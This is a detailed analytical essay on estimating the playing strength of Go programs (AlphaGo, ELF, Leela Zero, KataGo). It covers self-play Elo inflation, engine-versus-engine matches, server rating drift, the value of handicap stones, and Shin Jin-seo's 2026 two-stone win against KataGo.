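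*Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games* (2020) also found a tournament more informative than ratings recorded during training, because of self-play bias. It compared the two in games such as small-board Othello and Connect Four, using a final round robin of 33 players. In one Connect Four experiment, the training rating fell while the network's measured errors were shrinking, so self-play ratings can understate progress as well as overstate it.

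A round robin still compares networks within one family. Nash averaging ranks ELF's models against each other but doesn't show where AlphaGo would rank. Adding outside players with known ratings as anchors helps, but *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that redundant or one-sided opponents can shift Elo ratings even when the anchors stay fixed. It treats comparisons between papers as unreliable unless the tournaments are identical.

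### How large the inflation was

The simplest way to measure inflation is to play two networks many promotions apart against each other and compare the result with their rating gap on the graph. Vargo did this in *LZ's progression* (2018) for 11 promotions between 22 April and 14 May 2018. The promotion matches, about 4,700 games in all, implied that the newest network should score just over 93% against the oldest, a lead of about 455 points. In a 100-game match with 3,201 visits per move, it won 78–22, which implies a lead of 220 points. The graph therefore overstated the gain by a factor of about two.

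A second test in *LZ's progression* matched networks #212 and #202. Ten promotions at exactly 55% would predict a score of 88%, but #212 won 32–18, or 64%, which is what ten promotions at about 51.5% would give. The predicted rating gain was 3.5 times the measured one, although with only 50 games the two networks could have been almost equal in strength.

The tests against ELF v0 give a third estimate. A user called Uberdude collected them in chut's thread and reasoned that, since ELF had not changed, Leela Zero had really improved only by as much as it had closed the gap.

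| Evidence | Test games | Gain on the graph | Gain in the test | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 promotions, April–May 2018 | 100 | about 455 | 220 (plausibly 140–300) | 2.1 (1.5–3.3) |
| #202 to #212 | 50 | about 350 | 100 (plausibly 0–200) | 3.5 (at least 1.7) |
| Progress against ELF v0, 4 May–30 July 2018 | Not listed | 1,114 | 232 | 4.8 |
| Progress against ELF v0, 4 May–25 August 2018 | Not listed | 1,506 | 322 | 4.7 |

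The estimates measure slightly different things. Vargo's match played Leela Zero networks against each other, so any skill specific to beating closely related networks still counted as progress. The ELF figures exclude most of that skill, which may be why they give a higher inflation factor. Uberdude later argued in the thread *How strong is Leela Zero* (chut, 2019) that even the ELF figures understate the inflation. Leela Zero moved to larger networks during the period, and the tests fixed the number of playouts, so its networks got more computing time while ELF's computing time stayed the same.

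The often repeated factor of three has less evidence behind it than any of these. A user called MathAndreas mentioned "approx. factor 3" in the *Self Elo* discussion in November 2018 and gave no test data. It falls within the range of the forum tests and works as a rough summary of them, but it should not be applied to the whole graph, because the early networks improved in large jumps, to which luck at the gate adds little. Dividing 16,000 by three gives 5,333, which is close to AlphaGo Zero's 5,185, but only by coincidence, since the two scales start from different zero points.

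Some small matches suggest that luck and specialisation inflate self-play ratings more than adding up the rating gaps does. Vargo (2019) played networks ten promotions apart, 20 games per pair at equal time, without selecting the results. Together, the five matches from #157 to #207 imply that #207 would score 81% against #157, and it scored 75% (15–5). Fifty promotions at 35 points each would imply a nearly perfect score. With so few games the agreement could be luck, and the equal time limit also held back the later, larger networks. One of them, #167, lost 5–15 to the smaller #157, although the graph had risen by about 260 points between #157 and #166.

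### What a self-play curve can and cannot date

Within one training run, a self-play curve can show when progress slows. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) describes a later run of the SAI project in which the team used its uncalibrated ratings this way. When new networks stopped beating the current best for long enough, the team switched to a larger network, going from 4x128 to 12x256 in stages. It had decided in advance to end the run after 80,000 self-play games without a new best network, and reached that point after 1.4 million games.

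The opposite inference, from a rising rating to a stronger program, is weaker. In early 2019 chut marvelled that Leela Zero was still improving almost linearly while AlphaGo Zero's curve had flattened quickly. Other users replied, plausibly, that Leela Zero was weaker and had more room to grow. But each promotion adds roughly 40 points however small the real gain, so the slope of the graph largely reflects how often networks were promoted. When gennan used the 16,000 figure in 2020, moha warned that the rating could keep climbing long after the program had stopped improving. This had already happened in the 7×7 runs.

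The curve also can't show when Leela Zero matched AlphaGo, because no AlphaGo version appears on it. Leela Chess Zero's *Where do I start?* warns that its similar chart can't be used to compare even two of the project's own training runs. One user in the Online-Go forum thread *How strong is leela zero actually?* guessed that Leela Zero was "somewhere around AlphaGo Master level" and explained in the same reply why its ratings couldn't confirm this.

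Even with a known starting point, the self-play graph would give only a rough date for when Leela Zero matched AlphaGo. Suppose someone had established in May 2018 that Leela Zero needed another 300 real points to equal some AlphaGo version. If self-play inflated gains by a factor of two to five, the graph would have had to rise by 600 to 1,500 points, which would have taken about six to 16 weeks at that summer's pace of about 13 points a day. To compare Leela Zero with KataGo and ELF, Wu therefore ignored the graph and had roughly every fifth Leela Zero network play the other engines.

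## Matches between open engines

Matches between separately trained programs avoid most of the problems of self-play ratings. If neither program learned from the other's games, neither benefits from tricks that work only against its own predecessors. Nobody chooses the networks based on the match result, so luck is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. A direct match can also compare programs far apart in strength without adding up a chain of smaller rating gaps. Anyone can download both programs, so outsiders can check the match conditions.

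The open engines still share AlphaGo Zero's method, and some weaknesses seem to come with it. The research group FAR AI trained an adversary to exploit a blind spot in KataGo. According to FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary won 3.5% of its games against ELF's final network at 80,000 rollouts per move, without further training. It also worked against Leela Zero. Ordinary matches between these engines may never expose a blind spot they share.

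### ELF against Leela Zero in 2018

On 2 May 2018, Tian and Zitnick announced that the ELF prototype had beaten Leela Zero 200–0. The Leela Zero team pointed out a problem, and the next day Facebook published a correction. A flaw in the setup had given Leela Zero less time per move than intended. Facebook replayed the games with 50 seconds per move for both sides, and ELF won 198–2.

Leela Zero used its network of 25 April, which was a week old at the time of the announcement and was the strongest that anyone could download. A score of 198–2 implies a lead of about 800 Elo points, but with only two losses, any lead from about 570 to 1,170 is plausible. Tian and colleagues later reported a score of 980–18 over more games, also at 50 seconds per move. That implies a lead of about 700 points, with a plausible range of 610 to 790.

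The 700-point lead is between two complete programs, so it partly reflects how efficiently each used its graphics card. In the Leela Zero project's tests at a fixed number of playouts, the prototype scored 93% against network #132, which dates from about the same time. That score corresponds to a lead of only about 450 points. By either measure, the strength of the best open engine rose by several hundred points in a day. By late August, Leela Zero had narrowed the prototype's lead by about 320 points.

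Tian and colleagues put ELF's final model about 150 points above the prototype, which corresponds to a 70% score. This can be higher than the 60% scored at the end of the 1.5-million-step run because the team compared saved models with each other and chose one from 1.29 million steps. The paper gives no match score for the 150 points, so that figure is less certain than the 700.

### Leela Zero overtakes ELF

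Facebook released the final model, which Go players call ELF v2, on 13 February 2019. In a test that day, discussed in the forum thread *Elf OpenGo paper released* (2019), Leela Zero's network #204 beat ELF v2 60–34 at equal visits. The score leaves out two games that users in the thread blamed on misconfigured machines. It implies a lead of about 100 Elo points, though anything from 25 to 175 is plausible. In an earlier test, the older ELF v1 had won 33.5% of its games against Leela Zero's #200.

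These tests put Leela Zero ahead of ELF at equal visits in about January 2019. Users in chut's thread were running #198 in early 2019, and #204 was playing by mid-February, so #200 must have appeared between those dates.

Equal visits favoured Leela Zero, whose networks had grown to 40 blocks while ELF's had 20. The user Uberdude estimated that Leela Zero was probably taking more than twice as long per move. In *LZ's progression*, Vargo corrected for this by giving 3,201 visits to ELF v2 and 1,601 to Leela Zero's #213, and ELF won 19–18. With so few games, either program could have been 100 Elo points stronger, but Leela Zero had no large lead at equal time. The result fits the claim by Tian and colleagues that ELF was the strongest open engine "under equal hardware constraints".

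Leela Zero trained partly on games that ELF's networks had played, so its rise past ELF is not an independent replication of DeepMind's work. Wu thinks these games probably made it learn faster. A user in the forum thread *so basically leela zero has made 0 progress in the last 4mo* noticed that in one opening position, Leela Zero's newer networks had come to choose the same moves as ELF v1. Some of Leela Zero's strength in 2019 therefore came from Facebook's computers, and volunteers working alone would have reached the same level later. Training on ELF's games may also have helped Leela Zero do better against ELF than against other opponents of equal strength.

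### KataGo's joint rating of the three engines

In 2019 Wu rated all three engines together from about 21,000 games. As a framework for the ratings, Wu took roughly every fifth Leela Zero network from #30 to #225 and played about 45 games between any two that were fewer than 35 versions apart. These matches added up to around 10,000 games, nearly half the total. A typical network played about a dozen nearby versions.

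KataGo networks from different stages of training then played these Leela Zero networks, and ELF v2 played both families. The software chose opponents at random with probability proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the estimated chance of winning. This value is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.01 when one side wins 99% of the time, so an even match was about 25 times as likely to be chosen. The weighting favored more informative games, because in the Elo model the information a game is expected to give about the rating gap is also proportional to $p(1-p)$.

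At the end, Wu looked for the set of ratings that best explained all the results at once. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of games that network $i$ won against network $j$, the method chooses the ratings $R$ that maximise

$$\ell(R)=\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\log\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

apart from a small adjustment for a prior assumption. Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the Elo formula gives to a result that occurred. A network's rating has to fit its results against all its opponents, so one lucky match has little effect.

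Both sides had 1,600 visits per move and used the same rule for choosing which move to play. They picked their first 20 moves with some randomness, to avoid playing the same game repeatedly. ELF's network ran inside Leela Zero's engine, which can load it directly.

The last several Leela Zero networks, up to #225, were well above ELF. They date from 2019, since Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* presented the comparison later that year. KataGo's second run, which ended in June 2019, finished slightly above ELF. According to KataGo's page, its final network was about as strong as Leela Zero's #200 at equal visits. Leela Zero's #200 was about five months older and had twice as many blocks. Wu warns that comparing at equal visits favors Leela Zero here too.

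Wu also played three direct matches of 400 games against ELF, this time running ELF on Facebook's own engine. Both programs ran on one V100, a data-centre graphics card.

| Conditions | KataGo's wins | KataGo's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 playouts per move | 239 of 400 | 69 ± 36 |
| 9 seconds per move | 246 of 400 | 81 ± 36 |
| 7.5 seconds per move | 254 of 400 | 96 ± 37 |

In the two timed matches, ELF searched 16,000 playouts per move. It evaluated positions in batches, which makes better use of a graphics card, and Wu doubled the batch size for the 7.5-second match to speed ELF up. The margins in the table are two standard deviations. KataGo's lead was larger than the margin in all three settings, so it was stronger in each. The results are too close together to show whether its lead grew with more search.

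### KataGo's lead in 2020

KataGo's third run made it much stronger than the other open engines. KataGo's tables rate that run's final network at 1,919 and the second run's at 908, both from the same pool of games at 1,200 visits per move. The page with the tables also gives a rough range of 1,250 to 1,450 for a late Leela Zero network, #272, which would put KataGo 470 to 670 points ahead.

Users ran their own tests of KataGo in early 2020, partway through this run. Wu, who posts as lightvector, had just released a faster version with better networks. In the thread *KataGo V1.3* (lightvector), Wu hoped it would pull "more clearly ahead" for anyone who had found the two programs roughly equal. In the same thread, Vargo reported three tests and another user reported a 130-game match that used a book of prepared openings. The ranges below are plus or minus two standard deviations.

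| KataGo network | Opponent | Conditions | Score | KataGo's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 blocks | Leela Zero #261 | Equal time | 30–10 | 190 points (65 to 320) |
| 20 blocks | Leela Zero #263 | 36,000 playouts against 20,000 | 91–39 | 147 points (92 to 202) |
| 15 blocks | ELF v2 | About 3,200 visits each | 24–13 | 106 points (−15 to 225) |
| 15 blocks | ELF v2 | 700 visits against about 800 | 32–8 | 240 points (105 to 380) |

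The 20-block KataGo network in both Leela Zero matches is rated 1,269 in KataGo's tables, 650 points below the rating at the end of the run. KataGo had therefore overtaken Leela Zero by early 2020, on home hardware and by a clear margin, months before its strongest networks appeared. Unlike Leela Zero, it had trained without anyone else's games for the first 117 of the run's 157 days, so it is a better independent test of how long outsiders needed to develop a program this strong.

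According to KataGo's page, networks from the public run that followed beat various benchmark opponents more than 80% or 90% of the time, even with much less computing power. The project was still adding stronger networks in April 2026, according to its news page.

### Why match results do not fit one scale exactly

ELF v2 never changed, but its match results imply different ratings on KataGo's scale. KataGo's final network of June 2019 is rated 908 and beat ELF by about 80 rating points, which would put ELF near 830. Vargo's 24–13 result also implies about 830, while the 32–8 result implies about 695. According to KataGo's page, a 15-block network, apparently the one Vargo used, almost matches ELF. That network is rated 935, so ELF would have to be rated higher. Chance and different settings could explain much of this 240-point spread, but the opening can also distort results between particular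 programs.

Wu described the problem in a mailing-list thread, *CGOS source on github* (Yamashita, 2021). Some programs play Mi Yuting's flying dagger, an extremely complicated corner opening with at least five or six deep traps. In some pairings, perhaps 30% of games follow this opening, and one program may fall into the same trap each time, which puts it at a disadvantage however well it plays otherwise. Leela Zero's latest networks consistently chose one losing line. Adding randomness to the opening often doesn't help, because a program can be very strongly biased toward the wrong move.

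Ladders cause similar trouble. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, reported in the same thread that a version searching only 15 playouts per move had twice beaten a late Leela Zero network searching 400. Both wins came from nearly identical ladders in the opening. Wu guessed that with tens of thousands of playouts, ladder problems might lower a program's rating by only 20 to 50 points, because the search can correct most errors before they lose the game.

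Wu suggested reducing these distortions by starting games from positions about 20 moves into many professional games, with each program playing both colours. Computer chess already uses forced openings in this way. Until Go tests do the same, a gap of 50 or even 100 points between two engines may reflect a few openings more than general strength. Larger gaps, such as the 700 points between the ELF prototype and Leela Zero, are much more reliable evidence of a difference in strength.

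The same traps make it hard to guess how AlphaGo would do against a modern engine. Wu thought there was a good chance that both Master and AlphaGo Zero would be vulnerable to the flying dagger. If so, a modern opponent that knew the opening could beat them more often than it would through general strength alone.

### The missing games against AlphaGo

All these matches are between open engines, so neither they nor more games of the same kind can show how the engines' ratings compare with AlphaGo's. Only rating differences between players who have met affect $\ell(R)$, so adding 500 points to every open engine's rating and leaving every AlphaGo version's rating unchanged would fit the data equally well.

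The uncertainty greatly affects the dates. Adding up the results above puts ELF v2 about 850 points, KataGo's June 2019 network about 930 points, and KataGo's June 2020 network about 1,940 points above Leela Zero's April 2018 network. On DeepMind's scale, the 40-block AlphaGo Zero is 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee. The table lines up the two scales in three ways.

| Assumed strength of Leela Zero in April 2018 | Open engine that would match the 40-block AlphaGo Zero |
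|---|---|
| 500 points above AlphaGo Lee | KataGo, June 2019 |
| Equal to AlphaGo Lee | KataGo, early 2020 |
| 500 points below AlphaGo Lee | KataGo, June 2020 |

Changing the starting point by 1,000 points shifts the date by a year. The calculation also assumes that a point represents the same difference in strength on both scales, although both scales are probably somewhat inflated and the matches used different amounts of search. Matches between open engines cannot show which row is right.

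Several people have nevertheless published lists that rank open engines and sometimes AlphaGo too. In *Home-made Elo ratings for some engines* (2018), a forum user began testing engines on a home PC, partly because it was hard to find out what hardware the programs on public servers used. According to Ecosyste.ms, the user breakwa11 started *GoAIRatings* in October 2018 to estimate ratings "by real games" and last updated it in December 2020. An AlphaGo rating on such a list can only come from DeepMind's published figures or through other players, such as professionals who faced both AlphaGo and the open engines.

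Fairbairn (2021), in *5-year retrospective of AI*, reported ratings from a 2021 Korean list that put AlphaGo Zero at 5,185, KataGo above 5,000, AlphaGo Lee at 3,739 and Master at 3,665. The figures for Zero and Lee are DeepMind's own, but DeepMind rated Master at 4,858. At 3,665, Master would win about one game in 6,300 against AlphaGo Zero, but it won 11 out of 100. Wu replied that Master's rating had to be a typo or another mistake. KataGo's place just below AlphaGo Zero is no more reliable, since the two never played.

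The forum thread *Bot strength* (wineandgolover) discusses another informal list. The list's maker used measured results for KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF, but had no direct comparison for placing AlphaGo. The user gennan thought the list was useful at most as a ranking, and another user objected that it omitted the number of visits and the thinking time.

### Arguments from similar training

Without a match against DeepMind's models, the makers of open engines have compared training. Tian and colleagues call ELF's final model "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's 20-block models, which are AlphaZero and the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. The claim does not cover the 40-block AlphaGo Zero.

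The models have a lot in common. ELF's network has the same 20x256 size, and the team copied most of the published training settings. Like AlphaGo Zero, ELF used 1,600 rollouts per move in its training games, learned from the latest 500,000 games, and processed 2,048 positions at each training step. Like AlphaZero, it did not use a gate. It played about 13 games for each training step, between AlphaGo Zero's seven and AlphaZero's 30.

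DeepMind had left out some details that can affect an engine's strength considerably, as the ELF team's own experiments show. One is the virtual loss, a temporary penalty that stops parallel parts of a search from all examining the same move. The ELF team had to guess its size and chose 1. A prototype that used 0.1 scored only 22% against the version that used 1, a loss of about 220 Elo points with the same network. DeepMind's choices could have been better or worse than Facebook's.

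Networks of the same size can differ in strength. In another experiment, Tian and colleagues trained two small 5x64 networks for 12 hours each, one by AlphaGo Zero's procedure and one by AlphaZero's. The AlphaZero version won 100–0, probably because its procedure keeps the machines busier and so completes more training in the same time. ELF's similarities to DeepMind's 20-block models make it plausible that they were in the same range of strength, but ELF could have been a few hundred Elo points stronger or weaker.

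Wu made a similar argument about Leela Zero in Fairbairn's thread. Leela Zero's late networks had 40 blocks, like the final AlphaGo Zero, and it had trained on about 21 million games to AlphaGo Zero's 29 million. If both had improved at similar rates, Leela Zero would be perhaps 100 to 300 points weaker, and later improvements to its search would close some of that gap. Wu was "relatively sure" that KataGo had passed AlphaGo Zero, because KataGo led Leela Zero by much more than the estimated gap and used many techniques that were unknown in 2017.

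Wu gave no date for this, but the guess implies a date in the first half of 2020. If AlphaGo Zero was 100 to 300 points stronger than Leela Zero's #272, its rating on KataGo's scale would be about 1,350 to 1,750. KataGo's networks passed 1,350 in early 2020 and 1,750 shortly before the run ended that June.

The weak point in Wu's argument is the assumption that Leela Zero and AlphaGo Zero improved at similar rates. Wu notes that bugs slowed the first 10% to 15% of Leela Zero's run, and that ELF's games later helped it. Leela Zero also started with small networks and enlarged them during the run. Some of these differences slowed Leela Zero and others helped it, and nobody has measured their combined effect. The argument is a good reason to think KataGo had overtaken AlphaGo Zero by the middle of 2020, but it can't rule out an earlier or somewhat later date.

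## Games against professionals and ratings on public servers

Professional Go players are the strongest opponents that AlphaGo and the open engines have in common. Games against them could in principle connect AlphaGo's ratings to those of the open engines, but the programs almost never lost.

| Program and date | Opponents | Score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee, March 2016 | Lee Sedol | 4–1 | Two hours a side, then 60-second periods |
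| AlphaGo Master, around New Year 2017 | Top professionals, online | 60–0 | Fast online games |
| AlphaGo Master, May 2017 | Ke Jie | 3–0 | Three hours a side |
| ELF prototype, by 2 May 2018 | Four professionals, five games each | 20–0 | 50 seconds a move for ELF, no limit for the professionals |

The conditions of the ELF games favored the humans. According to Tian and colleagues, Kim Ji-seok, Shin Jin-seo, Park Yeonghun and Choi Cheolhan were then ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world, and Facebook offered them a significant bonus for winning. They could think for as long as they liked. Most games took three to four hours, and one took more than six. ELF ran on a single V100 graphics card, used about 80,000 rollouts per move and did not search during its opponent's turn.

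The score makes the games look more one-sided than they were. Tian and colleagues plotted ELF's estimate of its winning chances in eight of them and found sudden drops, which they attributed to weaknesses such as ladders. The professionals gained an advantage at those moments but could not hold it to the end.

### What a clean sweep proves

A program that wins each game with probability $p$ wins $n$ games in a row with probability $p^n$. The lowest $p$ that gives a sweep at least a 5% chance is

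$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Sweep | Lowest win rate that fits | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Master against Ke Jie, 3–0 | 37% | −94 |
| ELF against Shin Jin-seo, 5–0 | 55% | 34 |
| ELF against all four professionals, 20–0 | 86% | 317 |
| Master online, 60–0 | 95% | 516 |

The 3–0 result alone is consistent even with Master being slightly weaker than Ke Jie. The longer sweeps show that the programs were far stronger than their opponents, but not by how much. A program rated 800 points above the professionals would have a 55% chance of winning 60 games in a row, and one rated 1,500 points above them would have a 99% chance. Proving a lead of 800 points by this standard would take about 300 straight wins.

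AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol 4–1. Because it lost a game, the result sets an upper as well as a lower limit on its strength, but the two are far apart. At 95% confidence, the score is consistent with any win rate from 28% to 99%, which corresponds to a rating between 161 Elo points below Lee Sedol's and more than 900 above it.

ELF won all 20 of its games and AlphaGo Lee won four of its five, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If the two programs had been equally likely to lose any given game, a single loss in 25 games would have been AlphaGo Lee's 20% of the time. The programs also faced different opponents, and AlphaGo Lee ran on 48 TPUs.

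A sweep is more useful when combined with a match between programs. Grace (2020) notes in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that Master's 3–0 win does not prove it was better than Ke Jie. But AlphaGo Zero later beat Master 89–11, so Zero would be the favorite against Ke Jie if Master could win more than 11% of its games against him. The sweep's lower limit of 37% for Master's win rate is well above that. This is good evidence that AlphaGo Zero was superhuman, although it assumes that an advantage over Master carries over to games against people.

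The same reasoning gives only a rough date for the open engines. By 2 May 2018, almost 26 months after the match in Seoul and about 16 months after Master's online games, one of them was too strong for leading professionals. It may have reached AlphaGo Lee's level by then, since it lost no games, but its games against professionals can't show whether it was close to Master's.

In April 2020, Wu tried to compare later engines with Master's 60–0 record in the forum thread *Strength as error distribution* (moha). Wu thought that KataGo and Leela Zero could probably do about as well, apart from an occasional game lost to a blind spot or a ladder, but doubted that AlphaGo Lee could have. Wu's evidence was anecdotal. It came from people's use of the engines to review professional games, and from server games in which the engines gave professionals a handicap, often on hardware perhaps ten times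 weaker than Master's.

### How servers rate players

Public servers collect far more games than any exhibition match, and they gave programs their first regular ratings. Grace cites David Fotland, who wrote an early Go program and warned that older data are poor because programs seldom entered human tournaments.

People and programs share the same rating pool on KGS, OGS (Online-Go) and the Chinese server Fox. KGS estimates a player's rank from about six months of results and gives recent games more weight. OGS updates a player's rating and its margin of error as results come in. Fox promotes or demotes players according to their record over a set number of games. The amateur ranks on these servers end at about 9 dan, so a superhuman program soon reaches the top rank and stays there however much it improves. Master is the only AlphaGo version that played on public servers, and its unbroken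 run of wins gives no finite rating.

Even on a scale without a top rank, it takes a very large number of games to show that a program with no close rivals has improved. If the program beats the next-best player 99% of the time and then gains 121 points, its score rises to 99.5%. It now loses one game in 200 instead of one in 100, a difference so small that a single accidental loss can hide it.

The games are often quick and informal. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz, in *Go Lives*, that professionals on Fox play the Chinese program FineArt at one minute per move. Morse also said that people who secretly use AI are very common online. Some of the strong "human" accounts whose results determine a program's rating may therefore be programs too.

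### Drift on the Computer Go Server

CGOS, the Computer Go Server, avoids the problems with human players because only programs play there. It pairs them automatically and computes Elo ratings anchored to GNU Go, an old and much weaker program. Both Leela Zero and KataGo played on it, but usually with little search. On 22 January 2021, for example, a 40-block KataGo network played Leela Zero's network #286 under an account name that indicated 400 playouts per move.

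Wu wrote in Yamashita's thread that people often ran CGOS programs at 200 or 800 playouts. The ELF prototype had used 100 to 400 times as many playouts in its games against the professionals. Wu thought the CGOS programs still played at top professional level or better with so little search, except in ladders, which could lose them whole games. A CGOS rating therefore applies to one account with one set of settings, and the same network may appear under several names with different ratings.

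CGOS ratings also changed meaning over time. Coulom showed this by reconnecting Crazy Stone in January 2021 with the same neural network and hardware as a version from three years earlier, expecting it to be almost equally strong or slightly stronger.

| CGOS account | Rating in January 2021 |
|---|---|
| CrazyStone-18.04, the older account | 4,065 |
| CrazyStone-57-TiV, the same network reconnected | 3,618 |

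Taken literally, the 447-point gap means the program should beat its own copy 93% of the time. Coulom suspected that the gap arose because many older, mid-strength programs had left the server. They used to beat GNU Go, the anchor, easily and lose easily to the neural-network programs, which connected the top of the list to the anchor. Without them, new programs had to earn their ratings more directly against GNU Go and could not climb as high. Yamashita, who runs the server, added that it had gone through three eras, dominated by Zen, Leela Zero and KataGo, with only a few games between Zen and Leela Zero.

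Yamashita had seen a similar distortion in Japanese chess. Ichiyo Shimizu, the strongest woman in Yamashita's list of professionals, was rated 1,578 based on all her games, but 1,286 based only on her games against men. Women and men rarely played each other, so only a small number of games connected the two groups.

Yamashita tried to fix the CGOS list by treating the two Crazy Stone accounts as one player. The combined account was rated 3,778, but the old version of Zen fell only from 3,999 to 3,968. Coulom concluded that the change had fixed nothing and called the all-time rankings "a bit meaningless".

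Because of the drift, a program that joined CGOS in 2021 could look about 450 points weaker than an equally strong one that had joined in 2018. Comparing their ratings would make progress since 2018 look slower than it was, and any estimate of when open engines caught up would be too late.

### Handicap games and the value of a stone

Handicap stones avoid the ceiling, because a professional who takes enough of them wins some games. But converting those stones into rating points is difficult.

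KataGo's estimates give one way to convert a lost move into Elo points. In moha's thread, gennan noted that KataGo gave Black a 44% chance of winning on an empty board with a komi of 7.5, and 6.2% if Black passed on the first move. By the Elo formula, those chances correspond to deficits of 42 and 472 points, so the lost move was worth 430 points. Wu replied that the estimates reflected KataGo's training games, which used the equivalent of perhaps 300 or 400 visits per move. With more search, a lost move would be worth more Elo points.

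To cover weaker and stronger players too, gennan fitted a curve to several sources:

$$\text{Elo} = \frac{400}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{200}{(3400-R)^{0.3}} - 2250$$

Here $R$ is a rating on the European scale, where 100 points equal one full handicap stone. The figure of 3,400 is gennan's guess at the rating of perfect play. As $R$ approaches 3,400, the value of a stone in Elo points grows without limit, because nobody can win an even game against a player who makes no mistakes from a winning position.

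| Starting level | European rating | Elo value of one more stone |
|---|---|---|
| Strong amateur, 3 dan | 2,300 | 123 |
| New professional, 1 dan | 2,700 | 230 |
| Best humans in 2020 | 3,050 | 637 |

The last row is the least certain because it depends on how strong perfect play is. In 2020, participants in moha's thread estimated that perfect play was about 3.5 to 4 stones stronger than KataGo at the amount of search they were considering. Morse told Lantz in 2026 that KataGo was within one stone of perfect play.

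Handicap games can also give a poor estimate of an engine's strength. To estimate KataGo's rank, gennan used a few games against YeonWoo, a Korean 1 dan professional. KataGo seemed about three stones stronger, which put it level with AlphaGo Lee on gennan's chart. Wu objected that both KataGo and Leela Zero had to be at least close to Master. Much of the disagreement came from the amount of search, as gennan estimated that KataGo had used about 1,000 visits per move in those games and guessed that Master had used about a million.

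Engines also differ in how well they handle a handicap, even when they are equally strong in even games. KataGo has a mode that Wu trained by having it play itself with unequal numbers of playouts, so that it learned to press a weaker opponent. The training gained about 250 Elo points in handicap games against the original Leela, with little effect on even games. Wu calculated that the result of a three-stone match could shift by 400 to 700 Elo points depending on whether each side had such training.

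Before 2026, professionals usually lost to AI even with a two-stone handicap. Morse estimates in Lantz that FineArt won about 90% of its two-stone games on Fox. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go* reports that Lee Sedol had never played AI without a handicap since retiring, and had lost even with two stones.

### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, by then the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone handicap against KataGo in a best-of-three match in Seoul and won 2–1. IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026) describes him as the first professional to beat KataGo with two stones in an official game. Eight years earlier he had lost all five of his even games against ELF.

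KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards and had 20 seconds per move. Shin had five hours per game and then one 30-second overtime period. The organizers stopped KataGo from thinking during Shin's turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) says that the handicap stones and the extra time were meant to give the two sides roughly equal chances.

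| Date | Result | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 moves |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 moves |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 moves |

White received only half a point of komi, so the two handicap stones were worth one and a half free moves. In Lantz, Morse put this at about 18 points, and 羊城晚报 gives about 17. KataGo-style estimates shown during the games started with Shin at a 99% chance of winning.

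In the first game, KataGo played a very unusual third move. Morse says the move made Shin expect moves designed to exploit him, so he played too cautiously and later too aggressively. His winning chances began to fall after move 70, and by move 102 he was behind.

In the second game he changed his approach and chose Mi Yuting's flying dagger, the trap-filled opening sequence that distorts matches between engines. According to IT之家, the sequence lasted until move 53 and filled almost a quarter of the board, while his estimated chances of winning stayed at 99%. Morse's explanation is that the player had memorized the right answers, which people had learned from KataGo itself. The long sequence also left less of the board on which he could lose his lead. A fight in the center later cut his estimated chances to 89%, but he won the fight.

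The third game had no major fight. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin concentrated on secure territory, turned a large area in the upper center into points, and had the game under control early. By Morse's count, he gave up only about seven of his 18 points over the whole game, some deliberately to keep the position simple.

### Why KataGo's lead looked so small

The result seems hard to reconcile with KataGo's lead over AlphaGo Lee. In 2020 gennan judged AlphaGo Lee equal to the best humans. DeepMind said Master was three stones, or two and a half free moves, stronger than AlphaGo Lee, and Wu thought KataGo was already near Master's level in 2020. If Shin was about as strong as AlphaGo Lee, KataGo should still have had an advantage of about one free move after giving him two stones. At 430 points per free move, KataGo would win 92% of such games, and Shin would have about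 a 2% chance of winning at least two out of three. Even at 238 points, the figure from DeepMind's games between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Fan, his chance would be about 11%.

The ELF games lead to the same problem. Adding up the Elo gaps from matches between open engines puts KataGo's June 2020 network about 1,240 points above the ELF prototype, which had beaten Shin 5–0. KataGo has since trained for six more years.

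Much of the puzzle comes from assuming that a large Elo lead must mean many handicap stones. A two-stone handicap is worth one and a half free moves, and the table shows the Elo lead KataGo would have in even games if that handicap made the match exactly fair.

| Basis for the conversion | KataGo's lead over Shin |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee against AlphaGo Fan, 238 points per free move | about 360 points |
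| KataGo's winning chances after a pass, 430 points | about 645 points |
| Master against AlphaGo Lee, 448 points | about 670 points |
| gennan's curve, starting from the best humans | about 1,100 points |

On gennan's curve, a two-stone handicap is consistent with a rating lead of more than 1,000 points. In April 2020, gennan had suggested that AlphaGo Lee might win a fair number of games against AlphaGo Zero with three stones if White kept its komi, and that the best humans, including Shin, might do the same. That handicap is worth two free moves, half a move more than Shin received. The three-stone gap that DeepMind reported between its programs may not apply to people, as Silver warned.

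The settings probably also weakened KataGo considerably. Morse told Lantz that the handicap mode was off, and thought KataGo could have won the second game with it on. If the 250-point gain Wu measured against the original Leela also applied against Shin, it would be worth more than half a free move, at 430 points per move. It might not apply, because a trick that fools a weaker program may not fool a human who has studied KataGo for years.

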